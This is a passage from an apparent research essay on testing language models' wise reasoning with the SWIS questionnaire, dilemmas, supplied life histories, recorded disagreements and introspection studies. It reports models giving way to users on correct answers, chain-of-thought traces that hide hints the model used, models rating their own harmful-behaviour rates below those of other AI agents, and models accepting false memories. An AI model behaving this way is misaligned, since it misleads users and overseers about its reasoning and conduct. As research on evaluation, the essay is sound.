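A variant of the headstone letter might concern three cousins who inherited a lakeside cabin. One of them had the roof replaced without asking the others, then sent them a bill. The letter comes from another cousin's husband, who keeps hearing about the dispute at dinner. Both letters involve a shared duty that everyone neglected, one person who acted alone, and a writer who is affected but has no vote. A model that had merely picked up the columnist's advice about headstones would get less help from it here. An evaluator can test the model on both versions, and if raters score its answers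 to the original much higher, familiarity probably accounts for some of its performance.

Psychologists have published the components of wise reasoning many times, so even when a dilemma is new, a model may well have learned that an answer should admit uncertainty, mention both sides and suggest a compromise. It could add a sentence on each to any advice. Raters would have to check whether the admission of uncertainty affects the advice, for example by making it depend on a detail that the dilemma leaves out.

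Judging the reasoning may also be difficult. Elsewhere in the same article, Johnson and colleagues cite evidence that models' explanations of how they reached an answer often do not match the process that produced it. They also warn that training on outputs can produce a model that pleases human judges for the wrong reasons. The raters in their benchmark would see only what a model writes. If that text does not reflect how the model reached its answer, a humility score would describe only the text.

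An evaluator can partly address this problem by changing one fact and checking whether the advice changes. Suppose a model says that the brothers' duty to pay depends on whether Dawn ever gave them a chance to object. The evaluator then adds that she sent them both the design a year ago and neither replied. If the model's advice shifts toward paying, the stated reason probably had some influence on it. If the advice stays the same, the reason seems to have had no influence. The SWIS lacks this kind of dependence when a model invents the conflict, but with a hypothetical dilemma the evaluator can test for it.

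### An early trial with GPT-4

In *Dear AI*, a 2024 BBC article, the science writer Robson describes asking Grossmann whether he could measure an AI's wise reasoning. Robson reports that Grossmann wrote prompts based on the Dear Abby letters for an informal test of GPT-4 and Claude Opus, and that three research assistants rated the answers.

One letter came from a newly married woman whose husband insisted that they go to bed at the same time. GPT-4 recommended an honest conversation, a compromise over bedtimes and, if that failed, counseling. Its answer scored two out of three each for recognizing possible change, seeking compromise and considering how the conflict might be resolved, but zero for both intellectual humility and considering different perspectives. The zeros make sense because GPT-4 had read only the wife's account and still declared that the husband's "controlling behaviour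 is not healthy."

Both models showed roughly this pattern across the letters. Grossmann's impression was that they might do better than people on several dimensions, but not on humility. He called the analysis "quick and dirty," and Robson points out that a proper comparison would need many more trials, with people and models answering the same prompts. Both models are now long out of date, so the result can't be used to judge current systems.

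The trial illustrates an advantage over the SWIS. GPT-4 could fail this test, and anyone can check that it did by reading the letter and the answer. If it had invented a quarrel on the SWIS and rated itself 4 for double-checking its opinion, readers could have compared that rating only with the invented story.

### Does a dilemma keep what matters?

A defender of dilemmas can say that they keep the reasoning and drop only the memory, which was never part of wisdom. On this view, psychologists ask people to recall a quarrel because they can't watch one, but with a model they can read the reasoning itself. The defender can also cite Robson's report that people who reasoned more wisely about the letters and news stories in Grossmann's studies tended to report happier relationships and less depressive brooding. Grossmann mentions a study in which standard measures of intelligence and personality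 accounted for only 14% of the variance in wise thinking, so the dilemmas don't simply measure how clever or agreeable someone is.

The critic answers that the dilemma leaves out the personal involvement that made the reasoning hard. Nearly anyone can see that Curt and Dawn should talk, but Curt himself would need wisdom to see it while holding the bill.

The critic has the stronger argument about people. The defender is right that memory is only a means, but most dilemmas remove the respondent's involvement along with the memory, and the experiments on Solomon's paradox give good reason to think that involvement matters. The well-being results don't show that the dilemmas are adequate either. They are correlations with what people say about their lives, and dilemma scores could correlate with those reports even if the dilemmas miss a large part of wisdom.

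For models, the answer depends on what the tester wants to know. People who bring a conflict to a chat model are often asking for advice, which puts the model in Abby's position, so a letter about a headstone is a fair sample of the work. The letter would test advice-giving better than the SWIS even if the model had conflicts of its own to remember, since a person can be foolish in her own disputes and still give good advice. Real advice-seekers stay in the conversation and often want support, so to be more realistic, the test should let the letter writer object to the advice and check whether the model still takes the husband's side into account.

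Some conflicts do involve the model, as when a user insists that it complete a task it has declined, or two agents need the same limited computing budget. Johnson and colleagues recommend including such problems, for example whether to carry out an ethically debatable request, so that evaluators learn how models reason about themselves as well as about people. But a described request is still hypothetical, and it puts the model in roughly the position of the students who imagined that their partner had been unfaithful. Imagining this was enough to lower the students' scores, but a model may not respond the same way.

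A tester could find out by writing three versions of one dispute, with the same facts and the same arguments on each side. A client and an editor disagree about whether a report is ready to send, and the editor is a human in the first version, another company's AI system in the second, and the model being tested in the third. Raters would judge the answers without knowing which version each came from, so the tester would first need to remove words such as "I" and "the editor". If the raters find less humility or perspective-taking in the answers to the third version, the model has something like Solomon's paradox, and its scores on other people's disputes probably overstate its wisdom. If the scores are equal, either being involved makes no difference to the model or the description wasn't enough to involve it. Only a dispute that takes place during the test could distinguish these explanations.

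The effect might also run the other way. People in a quarrel tend to cling to their own view, but a chat model, whose training rewards answers people like, may give up its view too easily once a user is annoyed. This can look excellent on a list of wise behaviors, because the model doubts its opinion, takes the user's perspective and offers a compromise. But if the report had a flaw in its argument, the editor who agreed to send it was only being agreeable. A rater can't tell this from the tone of the answer and has to know whether the report was any good.

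## Giving the model a history, or using one it has

A tester who still wants to ask about a past conflict can write a supplied history into the model's input, which is a biography or set of memories for the model to answer from. Or the tester can look for a recorded episode, which is a transcribed disagreement that the model actually took part in.

### Life stories, memory banks and interviews

Moon, Abdulhai and colleagues (2024) described Anthology, an early system for supplying histories, in *Virtual Personas for Language Models via an Anthology of Backstories*. They gave base models, which have had only the first stage of training, open-ended prompts such as "Tell me about yourself." and collected about 10,000 first-person life stories. They matched the narrators to real respondents in three Pew Research Center surveys and placed each story before the survey questions.

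Moon and colleagues compared the models' answers with people's by measuring how far answers would have to move along the response scale to turn one distribution into the other. In the survey on food and medicine, this distance was 0.227 for Llama-3-70B with life stories and 0.254 with a short biography. Two random halves of the human sample were only 0.057 apart. They report that their method, Anthology, consistently beat the others, but with Mixtral on the political survey, the short biography came closer to people's answers than any version of Anthology.

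They used base models because they found chat models unsuitable. A chat model wrote short, evasive life stories, and its characters did only positive and helpful things. This is awkward for a wisdom test, since people mostly want to test chat models.

*MemoryForge* (Tang and Guo, 2026) generates a whole life from a short description such as "a 35-year-old scientist in New York." It first writes a historical background and a list of milestones that would lead to this person. It then produces memories in three layers: summaries of life periods, accounts of regular activities, and single scenes. In each scene, a model playing the main character writes the character's thoughts and actions. When someone later talks to the character, the system retrieves only the memories relevant to the situation.

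Tang and Guo tested 200 characters on 10,000 questions. Two models graded the answers from 1 to 5, and no people took part in the evaluation. With GPT-5.4-Mini playing the characters, MemoryForge averaged 4.61 and an Anthology-style backstory averaged 4.35. Most of the gain came from how the characters spoke. The MemoryForge characters were less civil under provocation (4.52 against 4.92), so a richer past might lower a character's wisdom score even when the same model plays it.

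Ivey, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *InterviewPlayground*, simulated interviewees so that they could test AI interviewers without recruiting people every time. They gave each interviewee 200 generated memories. Each question retrieves five of them, with some random noise to imitate forgetting. To validate the system, they ran 15 studies with 450 people and five AI interviewers, and repeated them in simulation. The interviewers' results in the two settings correlated at .86 on average over 12 measures, but only at .60 for how comfortable the interviewees felt. Real people often didn't mention their discomfort until the questionnaire afterwards, whereas simulated interviewees tended to mention it during the interview.

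That is good evidence that researchers can use the simulation to compare interviewers, but it doesn't show that any simulated interviewee answers as a particular person would. Ivey and colleagues did not design the simulation to reproduce a particular person's answers.

Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, used a language model to imitate particular people. An AI interviewer talked to 1,052 American adults for about two hours each about their lives and opinions. The researchers put each transcript in the model's prompt, told it to answer as that person, and compared its answers with the person's own. The current version of the study uses Claude Opus 5.5.

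| What the model knew | Survey answers matched | Personality traits (correlation) | Economic games (average error, 0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demographics | 60.4% | .73 | .27 |
| Interview | 69.4% | .83 | .28 |
| Interview and other survey answers | 72.8% | .86 | .29 |
| The person's own answers two weeks later | 79.5% | .95 | .21 |

Giving the most common answer to every survey question would match 59.3% of answers, so demographics add very little and an interview adds about ten points. *AI Awareness* (2025) cites 85% for the study's earlier version, but that figure is accuracy divided by people's own consistency. The equivalent for the interviews here is 69.4 / 79.5, or 87%.

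Interviews did not improve predictions in the economic games, which were played for real money. The games included a prisoner's dilemma and a public goods game, similar to those Brienza and colleagues used to check SWIS scores against behavior. Park and colleagues suggest that interviews may show how people see themselves but not how they act under particular incentives. If so, a model that imitates someone from an interview may predict her SWIS answers fairly well but her behavior in a quarrel poorly.

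### Whose wisdom is it?

A tester could give a model a memory bank for Ruth, the retired nurse, including what she thought during the argument with her sister. The model could then answer every SWIS item correctly from the stored scene, but the score would describe Ruth, just as a novelist's ratings for a character describe that character.

If Ruth is a real person whom Park and colleagues interviewed, the score is a prediction of how she would answer. The tester can check it by giving Ruth the SWIS and comparing her answers with the model's. The tester can learn about the model only from this comparison, which measures how well the model imitates her.

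If a model imitated all 1,052 people perfectly, its average score would equal theirs. So the better the imitation, the less we can learn about the model from its scores. But if the simulated people scored half a point higher on average than the real ones, we would learn that the model tends to make people look wiser than they say they are, though not that the model itself is wise.

Researchers also have to check that a simulation reflects the individual. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) warns that a low average error isn't enough, because many simulated answers stay close to what the model would predict for people in general. Park and colleagues' best simulations pass this check on the survey. Their answers matched the individual's 73% of the time and those of a simulation with no information about her 64% of the time. Simulations given only demographics matched the no-information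 simulation more often than they matched the individual.

Self-ratings are an especially poor way to learn how a character behaves. Huang and Hadfi (2025), in *Beyond Self-Reports*, assigned personality traits to 100 GPT-4o characters and had each talk with 15 other agents, which played friends, relatives or colleagues and also rated the character. The characters' self-ratings correlated with the assigned traits at .93 or higher. But when people read the dialogues and rated openness, their ratings correlated at -.25 with the self-ratings and at .48 with the other agents' ratings. For extraversion, the two correlations were similar (.79 and .76). The human sample was small, but the result suggests that the characters were largely repeating their instructions when they rated themselves. *Are LLM Agents Behaviorally Coherent?* (2025) also describes agents that agreed in conversation although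 their survey answers implied that they should disagree.

A wisdom test could easily have the same problem. Ivey and colleagues set each interviewee's capacity for self-reflection to low, medium or high before generating the memories. A SWIS score from such a character would probably largely reflect that setting.

A tester could also give Ruth a new conflict and ask the model to reason about it as she would. This is a hypothetical dilemma with a detailed background, which may make it a better one. But the model still has to reason as Ruth, so the tester can't tell whether a narrow-minded answer comes from the model's own poor reasoning or from an accurate portrayal of her.

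### People, characters and models on one test

Xiao, Noh and Gonzalez-Franco (*Evaluating Developmental Cognition Capabilities of LLMs*, 2026) gave the same test to people, characters, and models with no assigned character. The test has 20 unfinished sentences, such as "When a promise is broken..." Raters use the completed sentences to assign a stage in Robert Kegan's theory of adult development. At stage 3, a person's judgment is largely shaped by other people's approval. At stage 4, they judge by their own values, and at stage 5, they can consider several value systems at once. Like wisdom tests, this test looks at whether people can step back from their own view, though it isn't a wisdom test itself.

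For the characters, Gemini 3.1 Pro answered six times as each of 23 people described in the literature, at stages from 2 to 5. Three models, including Gemini itself, assigned the intended stage to all 138 sets of answers. Two human raters judged 46 of the sets. They agreed on the intended stage for 65% of those and were never off by more than half a stage.

The answers from 83 real people were much harder to rate. The three human raters all agreed on only 23 of them, and a model's rating matched the human label exactly in 46% of cases. Xiao and colleagues conclude that simulated characters produce a cleaner signal than people do. Very consistent SWIS scores from supplied histories would therefore not be good evidence of validity, since the consistency may only show that characters are simpler than people.

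Finally, 29 models completed the sentences without being assigned a character. Most of the leading models scored between stage 4 and the transition to stage 5, and newer models scored higher than older ones. Gemini produced all these ratings, and no human checked them. Xiao and colleagues treat the stage labels as descriptions of text and decline to say that models have developmental stages. That caution seems right, because Gemini had already written convincing answers for several stages, and a model's default answers show which style it uses when nobody asks for another.

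### A disagreement the model was in

A recorded episode avoids the problem of imitation. Suppose a user asks a model to check a report. The model objects to a sales figure, the user insists the figure is correct, and after twenty messages they agree to add a footnote. The tester then asks the model how it reasoned during the dispute.

The five conditions for a meaningful SWIS score now look much better:

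1. **The event happened.** The transcript is evidence of that.
2. **The model was a party to it.** This holds if the tester asks the model that wrote the replies. If the developer has replaced it in the meantime, the new model would be rating its predecessor.
3. **The model reasoned during it.** Whether a model reasons in the full human sense is disputed, but the SWIS only needs considerations that affected the replies. A tester can restart the conversation from the middle with one fact changed and see whether the next reply changes too.
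4. **A trace remains.** The transcript does. The model's working text may not, because some systems remove it after each reply.
5. **The ratings depend on that trace.** This is still open, and the tester has to check it.

If the participant is the usual kind of language model, it has no private memories of the dispute, because its internal states come from its weights and the text in the context window. Systems save some of these states to avoid computing them twice, but a fresh copy of the model would compute practically the same ones from exactly the same text. So if the participant has more information about the dispute than an outside reader, it must come from working text that the reader can't see, or from its weights, which produced the replies and help it interpret them.

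The SWIS is also about conflicts in which people have something to lose, and it is less clear that a model does. Researchers can give the model a stake. In *Mind or Message?* (2026), two agents negotiate, each with a private table listing the points it gets for each possible outcome. The points give each agent a reason to resist the other, but nobody knows whether losing them matters to it in any further sense. A tester can still raise the number of points at stake and see whether the agent becomes less willing to consider the other side. If it does, the assigned stake has one of the effects that make wise reasoning hard for people.

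### A protocol for recorded disagreements

Nobody appears to have published a study that uses the SWIS this way, so what follows is a proposal. Huang and Hadfi's is the closest published study, but it measured personality and used characters.

1. Stage disagreements between the model and a person or another agent, or select real ones by a rule fixed in advance. If they are staged, make the model right in half of them and wrong in the other half, so that raters can distinguish fairness from giving in.
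2. Freeze each transcript, as the researchers did in *Mind or Message?*, so that later questions can't change the dispute. In a copy of the conversation, ask the model the 21 SWIS items about its own conduct, with "cannot tell" as an extra option.
3. Replace the names with "Speaker A" and "Speaker B" and have several people rate both speakers on the same items. Don't tell them which speaker is the model or how it rated itself.
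4. Compare the model's ratings with the human ones over many disagreements.
5. Have a different model rate the same transcripts. Do the same with a fresh copy of the participant, told only that it is reading an exchange between two speakers.

Blind rating is practical. In *Conversation Is a Two-Body Problem* (2026), a model judged anonymized transcripts, and a second model judging the same transcripts ranked the systems in the same order. Both judges came from Anthropic, so they may miss the same things. The researchers also compared the judges with five human experts. In a wisdom study, human raters should provide the main score, though they may still recognize a chat model by its style.

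If the model gives itself an average of 4.3 in step 4 and the raters give it 3.4, it overstates its wisdom by their standard. The correlation between the two sets of ratings shows whether the model rates itself higher in the disagreements where the raters also thought it did better.

The fresh copy can be used to test directly for self-flattery, as long as it is given the same text as the participant. If the participant rates the conduct half a point higher than the copy does, knowing that the conduct is its own probably raised the rating. Researchers can't run this test on people, because nobody can read her own quarrel as a stranger would.

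The comparison with a different model needs more care, since one model may simply be a better judge of transcripts. To allow for this, the tester can have models A and B each rate both their own conduct and the other's. Let *r*<sub>AB</sub> be the correlation between A's ratings of B's conduct and the human ratings of it. The average advantage of rating oneself is then

[(*r*<sub>AA</sub> − *r*<sub>BA</sub>) + (*r*<sub>BB</sub> − *r*<sub>AB</sub>)] / 2

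A model can rate itself more accurately than another model rates it simply because it is the better judge overall. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that A's ratings of itself correlate at .70 with the human ratings, while B's ratings of A correlate at .60. Self-rating is ahead by .10. If A's ratings of B correlate at .68 and B's ratings of itself at .58, self-rating is behind by .10 for B, and the average advantage is (.10 − .10) / 2 = 0.

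Raters also can't credit a model for a compromise it considered but never wrote down. If the model correctly reports having considered one, it will disagree with the raters and look less accurate. Predictions are a better test for such items. If the model claims that it would have given way had the user named a source, the tester can return to the frozen transcript, add a source and let the model reply again several times. The model has special knowledge of itself only if it predicts these replies better than another model can from the same text. *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025) sets a similar standard for introspection. Related tests have given conflicting results. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found an advantage for the model itself, while *Would this change your answer?* (2026) found none.

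The protocol still produces a useful score if the participant turns out to have no special knowledge. The human ratings measure how wisely the model behaved in an actual disagreement, regardless of its self-assessment. Its SWIS answers measure how well it can assess its own conduct.

### When the record is false

All of this depends on the transcript being genuine. Claudius, the shopkeeping model, had notes of a meeting that never took place, and other models also accept false accounts of the past.

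*OP-Bench* (Hu, Long and colleagues, 2026) tested models with 200 questions based on plausible but false versions of users' memories. A model that always resisted the false memory would score 100. GPT-4o-mini scored 68 with no memory system and between 22 and 27 with each of four memory systems. Gemini-2.5-flash scored 26 without a memory system and 14 to 17 with one. Both models are old, and the false memories were about the user's past rather than the model's. Still, a memory system made these models more likely to accept an event that its records did not contain. A user who tells such a model "we argued about this last week" may well get an account of the argument, even if there was no argument.

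Memories from real interactions can distort judgment too. *The Memory Trap* (Liang, Fernández Fisac and colleagues, 2026) compared six recent models with and without notes from earlier sessions. Notes from sessions with users who had sought emotional support made the models too generous when they judged mathematical work, arguments and poems. Notes from sessions with users who had described harm from uncritical feedback made them too harsh. Similar notes could shift a model's ratings of its own conduct, so a tester should remove them before asking the SWIS items. The tester should also supply the original transcript instead of the model's summary.

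To test whether a model can recognize a false record, the tester can mix transcripts of invented disagreements with real ones. If the model rates its conduct in the invented ones as readily as in the real ones, its willingness to answer is no evidence that an episode happened. The tester then has to rely on logs that the model can't edit.

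## How far this is the general problem of model self-reports

Even when nobody asks about their past, models can misdescribe how they reached an answer, how they usually behave or what is going on inside them. If an invented quarrel is the same kind of error, making self-reports more accurate might also prevent it, and a future model could take the SWIS much as a person does.

### Four kinds of self-report

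Take the model that argued with a user about a sales figure and agreed to add a footnote. A tester could ask it about four different things:

- its past: "Have you and this user disagreed before?"
- the reasoning behind an answer: "Why did you agree to the footnote?"
- its traits, meaning how it tends to behave: "Do you usually give way when a user insists?"
- its present internal states: "Is anything unusual happening in your processing right now?"

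For each answer, the tester needs to know whether there is a fact for it to match, whether it depends on that fact, and how to check. An answer can be true without depending on the fact. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) gives the example of a model that calls itself "a transformer-based language model" because its developers trained it to, not because it examined its own architecture. A model has introspective access only if an internal state or process causes its report, so that a different state would have led to a different report. People's SWIS ratings have to meet a similar condition.

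### How well people explain themselves

People are often wrong about why they did something. Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, argued that people have little or no direct access to the processes behind their judgments. In one study, disguised as a consumer survey, 52 people examined four pairs of nylon stockings and said which was best. The pairs were identical, but people chose the right-most pair almost four times as often as the left-most. Nobody mentioned position when asked why they chose a pair, and nearly everyone denied its influence when the interviewer suggested it.

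In another study, 81 students memorized word pairs before a word-association task. Those who had learned "ocean-moon" were more likely to say "Tide" when asked to name a detergent. Across eight such cues, learning the pair raised the share of target answers from 10% to 20%. The students remembered the pairs but almost never gave them as a reason. They said that Tide was the best-known detergent, or that their mothers used it.

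Nisbett and Wilson propose that people answer such questions from a general theory of what usually causes what. Their best evidence is that outsiders, who have only the theory to go on, give the same answers. They had 152 students read a scene from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run* in which a drunk mother accidentally lets her baby drown. Leaving a description of the baby's messy crib out of some versions made no detectable difference to how moving the students found the scene. Yet 86% of those who had read the description said it had added to the impact, and those who had not read it predicted almost the same effect.

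They also imagine a man who is asked why he enjoyed a party and replies that he liked the people. On their account, he has asked himself why people enjoy parties and then quickly checked his memory to confirm that his six worst enemies weren't there. The memory check is the only step an outsider could not have done.

The studies leave room for doubt. Nisbett and Wilson chose situations in which they expected people to be wrong, and they admit that some shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking foolish. *Telling Just What We Know (2025)* argues that the usual reading of the stocking study misunderstands what introspection is about. That seems fair, because a shopper could be right that the last pair seemed sheerer to her and wrong only about why.

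The stocking study also can't show which shoppers were wrong, because some would have picked the right-hand pair anyway. A Swedish group avoided this problem with a procedure called choice blindness. *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know* (Hall, Johansson and colleagues, 2006) presents the procedure as a continuation of the 1977 work. In the original experiment, described in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome* (Johansson, Hall and colleagues, 2005), the researchers showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographed faces and asked them to point to the more attractive face in each pair. On three trials, the experimenter used a card trick to hand them the face they had turned down, then asked why they had chosen it.

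People noticed at once on only 46 of the 354 trials where the faces were swapped (13%), and counting every later sign of suspicion raised this to at most 26%. Raters found the reasons people gave for a swapped face just as detailed, emotional and confident as the ordinary ones. Some reasons fit only the wrong face, as when someone who had chosen a blonde woman praised the dark hair of the woman in the photograph. The original choice still influenced other explanations, which mentioned features that only the chosen face had, such as a smile.

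This also applies when people take the SWIS. Someone who has forgotten how she reasoned in a quarrel will probably fill in something plausible and feel that she is remembering it. But most SWIS items are about what she did, such as double-checking her opinion, and people may remember a deliberate step better than they can detect the influence of a word pair. Even if she has forgotten her reasoning, she may still know what the other person said and how the argument ended, which limits what she can plausibly claim.

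### Why a model gave an answer

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic traced what happened inside Claude 3.5 Haiku as it added 36 and 59. One path through the network estimated the sum while another worked out the last digit. When they asked the model how it had reached 95, it described the school method of adding the ones, carrying the one and adding the tens.

Researchers could observe how the model had computed the sum, but the model's explanation apparently didn't depend on that computation. The model's training text describes the school method many times, so it could have given the same explanation however it had computed the sum.

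Reasoning models write out their working before they answer, so researchers can check whether that working mentions what influenced the answer. They plant a hint in the prompt, such as a note that names one option as correct, and if the model switches to that option, they look for a mention of the hint in its working. According to *Agentic Large Language Models (2026)*, a survey of the field, models used such hints but acknowledged them in only a minority of their traces. The survey also describes a 2023 test, quite similar to the stocking study, in which the correct answer to every example question came first and the models then favored the first option too.

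Leaving out a hint is a different fault from inventing a method, because the rest of the trace may be accurate. But in the dispute over the sales figure, the tester can't assume that a line in the trace such as "the user may have newer data" affected the reply, or that a consideration missing from it had no effect.

Some evidence is more encouraging. Plunkett and colleagues trained models to make choices using randomly generated weights, then asked them to report those weights. A model might learn, for example, to give a lot of weight to an apartment's natural light and hardly any to its size. In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) describe the reports as accurate, with strong controls against models working out the weights from the input. The models could not have learned the random weights from human text, so their reports must have drawn on something they had learned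 about their own choices.

Still, training may have given a model both the habit and separate knowledge of it, a possibility that Plunkett and colleagues raise themselves, as Singh and colleagues note. If so, a later change to the habit might not change the model's report.

*Identifying Introspection From the Inside (2026)* says that training can improve such reports. It also cites a finding that models need less training data to learn to explain themselves than to explain another model, which is some reason to think that a model starts with an advantage in explaining itself. But this kind of training needs a correct answer to compare the report with, which the researchers had.

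### What a model is usually like

Earlier studies found that models' self-ratings correlate weakly with their behavior, at only .09 in Contreras's comparison of 25 models. Even a higher correlation would not show that the models were describing themselves, because a model's statement that it sometimes gives in to pressure may describe that model or repeat what is generally true of AI assistants.

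In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) designed a test to separate these. They measured 12 systems on nine sets of behavior. Three recent models (Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro) count as two systems each, with and without reasoning. For sycophancy, they recorded how often each model dropped a correct answer under pushback in various school and professional subjects, then asked the model to predict its rate in each subject. A high correlation between the predicted and measured rates means that the model can predict in which subjects it gives way more often.

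They also put the same questions to each model about "capable AI agents in general," and checked how well other models' answers about themselves predicted this model's behavior. These are the average correlations:

| Whose answer, and about whom | Given a description of the situation | Given the exact test questions |
|---|---|---|
| The model, about itself | .04 | .24 |
| The model, about AI agents in general | .16 | .28 |
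| Other models, about themselves | .10 | .35 |

Seeing the test questions improved the predictions, but asking about "you" did not. The best predictor was the average measured behavior of the other models, which correlated with the model's own at .53 and didn't require asking any model.

The result closely resembles the one for readers of *Rabbit, Run*. Nisbett and Wilson found that people explained their own behavior much as outsiders would have, and Blandfort and Pawar found that models describe themselves much as they would describe any AI assistant. On some tests, such as the one about which subjects are hard, models behave so much alike that there is little specific to one model to describe. But on tests of whether agents keep to company policy, nearly all of the reliably measurable variation was specific to the model.

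The one consistent effect of naming the model in the question was that models put their own rates of harmful behavior about 15 percentage points below the rates they gave for AI agents in general. When asked how often it would abandon a correct answer, Llama-3.3-70B said 0% for every subject. Models would probably show the same bias on a wisdom questionnaire where every high number looks good, whether the quarrel is real or invented.

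The three recent models were more accurate than the smaller ones about how AI assistants behave in general, but they were no better at identifying which tendencies were their own. One limitation is that the models saw only the opening situation in the tests with long tasks, and even a model that could identify its own tendencies well might not foresee how such a task would develop.

Training models to predict their own behavior has had mixed results. *Agentic Large Language Models* describes a 2025 study by Binder and colleagues, in which a model trained this way predicted its behavior better than a second model trained on records of that behavior. Blandfort and Pawar also got better predictions after training a model on its own record, but the gains did not carry over broadly to other behavior. The training also changed the model's behavior, so its predictions partly described how it behaved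 before the training.

### What is happening inside a model now

Others can rarely check a person's report of pain. A model's reports are easier to test, because researchers can change its internal state and see whether the report changes too.

In experiments first published in 2025, Lindsey, at Anthropic, tested whether a model could detect a thought injected into its activations, the large sets of numbers it computes as it processes text. Lindsey recorded the activations while the model handled a request to talk about one word, such as "bread," and subtracted the average for other words. The result served as the model's internal pattern for bread. Lindsey then told the model that researchers might inject a thought, added the pattern to its activations on some trials, and asked whether it detected one.

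To succeed, the model had to say it noticed something before naming the word, and then name the right one. At the best setting, Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded on about 20% of trials. In 100 trials without an injection, it never claimed to detect a thought. The injections also did not make it say yes more often to unrelated questions, so a general tendency to agree can't explain the result.

The model failed on the other 80% of trials, sometimes oddly. With the pattern for "ocean" injected, it denied noticing any thought but added, "The ocean remains calm and undisturbed." When Lindsey asked only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, without mentioning injections, just 2 of 50 answers suggested that it had noticed the injected word. SWIS items also give the respondent no indication of what to look for inside itself.

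Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, later repeated the experiment with 821 concepts on two large models whose weights are public, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. Qwen detected up to 54% of injections and Llama up to 32%, depending on which layer of the network received the injection, again with no false alarms in the control trials. But neither model named the right concept more than about 14% of the time. Of Qwen's 4,733 wrong guesses, 75% were "apple."

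They conclude that the models detect that something is unusual and then make up what it is, and they compare this to Nisbett and Wilson's account of people. Their controls also give reason for caution about the detection itself. At one setting, Qwen under injection said 29% of the time that it felt as though it had hands.

*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness (2026)* traces the ability to detect injected thoughts to a late stage of training, in which a model learns from pairs of preferred and rejected replies. Before its later training, Gemma 3 27B claimed to detect a thought about 40% of the time, whether or not one had been injected. The trained model made no false claims but detected only 11% of the injections. When the researchers removed an internal direction connected with refusing requests, detection rose to 64% and false claims to 7%. They suspect that training models to deny having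 thoughts also keeps them from reporting thoughts they can detect.

The most serious criticism is that a model that seems to detect an injected thought may only be noticing that something about the trial is odd. Singh and colleagues added trials in which they changed only the text, telling the model that it was obsessed with some word. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen3-32B often reported these as injected thoughts. Even when the researchers offered "the text was manipulated" as a possible answer, neither model could reliably distinguish manipulated text from injected thoughts.

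Smaller models may not detect injections at all. *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT) (2026)* reports that an injection pushed Llama-3.1-8B toward "yes" just as strongly when it was asked whether humans can breathe underwater as when it was asked about the injection. Text in the prompt can also distort the answer. *Latent Introspection (2026)* reports that including a document favorable to introspection in the prompt raised Llama-3.3-70B's false alarm rate to 97%.

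A model's report of its own settings can also be only an inference from its own text. *In-Context Neurofeedback (2026)* describes a study in which models reported their own sampling temperature. They generally reported a high temperature after writing a "crazy" sentence and a low one after writing a factual sentence, whatever the true setting. A different model that read the same text could infer the temperature just as well.

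The injection studies give fairly good evidence that an altered internal state can cause some large models to report that something is unusual, but much weaker evidence that a model can say what the state is. How far this applies to the best current models is unclear, because outsiders can't inject anything into a closed model, and no laboratory appears to have published the test for a closed model newer than Opus 4.1.

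### Reports of experience

Models can also report that they are having experiences. Berg, de Lucena and Rosenblatt (2025), in *Large Language Models Report Subjective Experience Under Self-Referential Processing*, told seven models to "focus on any focus itself" and keep feeding their output back into their input, then asked what, if anything, was "the direct subjective experience." Six reported an experience on at least 96% of 50 trials, and Gemini 2.0 Flash did so on 66%. When the models instead wrote about Roman history or the concept of consciousness, or received only the final question, six of the seven almost never reported an experience. Claude 4 Opus was the exception and reported one on every trial when it received only the question.

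Whether there is a fact for such a report to match is disputed, and Berg and colleagues say that their results are not direct evidence of consciousness. They also tested whether Llama 3.3 70B was role-playing, which is the obvious explanation because the instruction reads rather like a guided meditation. They strengthened or weakened internal features associated with deception and role-play. Weakening these features sharply increased the model's claims of experience, though it should have reduced them if the model had been playing a part.

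This is a difficulty for the role-play explanation, but it doesn't show that the claims are true. Developers commonly train models to deny having experiences, and the intervention may have weakened the effect of that training without making the models' claims more accurate. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* could check for a similar problem because the researchers knew on which trials they had injected a thought, so they could count how many of the additional claims were false. Nobody can do this for claims of experience, because researchers don't have trials on which they know the experience was absent.

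### Where the parallel holds

| What the report is about | Is there a fact to match? | Does the report depend on it? | How can a tester check? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A quarrel before a fresh conversation | Only that there was none | An invented account cannot | Knowledge of the system and its logs |
| The reasoning behind an answer | Yes, the computation | Sometimes, and training can help | Trace the computation, or change the input |
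| Traits | Yes, the model's behavior | Little, beyond what holds for AI in general | Measure the behavior |
| An injected thought | Yes | In some large models, more for its presence than its content | Compare trials with and without an injection |
| Experience | Disputed | Unknown | No agreed method |

An invented quarrel is much like the other failures. A model trained on human text nearly always has a plausible answer available, whatever the facts are. It can describe a considerate colleague as easily as the school method of addition or an assistant that never gives in. People have plausible answers available too, which is why the shoppers could praise one of four identical pairs of stockings. In all these cases, a fluent and confident answer is very weak evidence that the speaker had access to what it describes.

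Despite this similarity, the story of the quarrel with Dana can't be corrected the way a mistaken account of addition can, because the quarrel never happened. Researchers can compare a model's account of its addition with how it actually added, measure the difference, and train the model to reduce it. But if the model says that Dana spoke first, no examination of its network could reveal that she actually spoke second. A developer could train it to tell the same story and give the same ratings every time, but this would not make the ratings any more accurate.

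The only accurate report a model can give about the quarrel is that it never happened. If the model instead rates its perspective-taking during the quarrel, a 2 is no more accurate than a 4.

How the model wrote the story is also a matter of fact. Perhaps it chose an office because quarrels at work are common in its training text. A model with very good introspective access might report this correctly, and researchers could in principle check it. But such a report would explain the reasoning behind the answer, including how the model made up Dana. The model would still have no argument with Dana to remember.

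The man at the party may have had only a general theory of why people enjoy parties, but he could check it against his memory of who came. A model asked to recall a quarrel has an excellent general theory of quarrels but no memory of one to check it against.

### What better introspection would change

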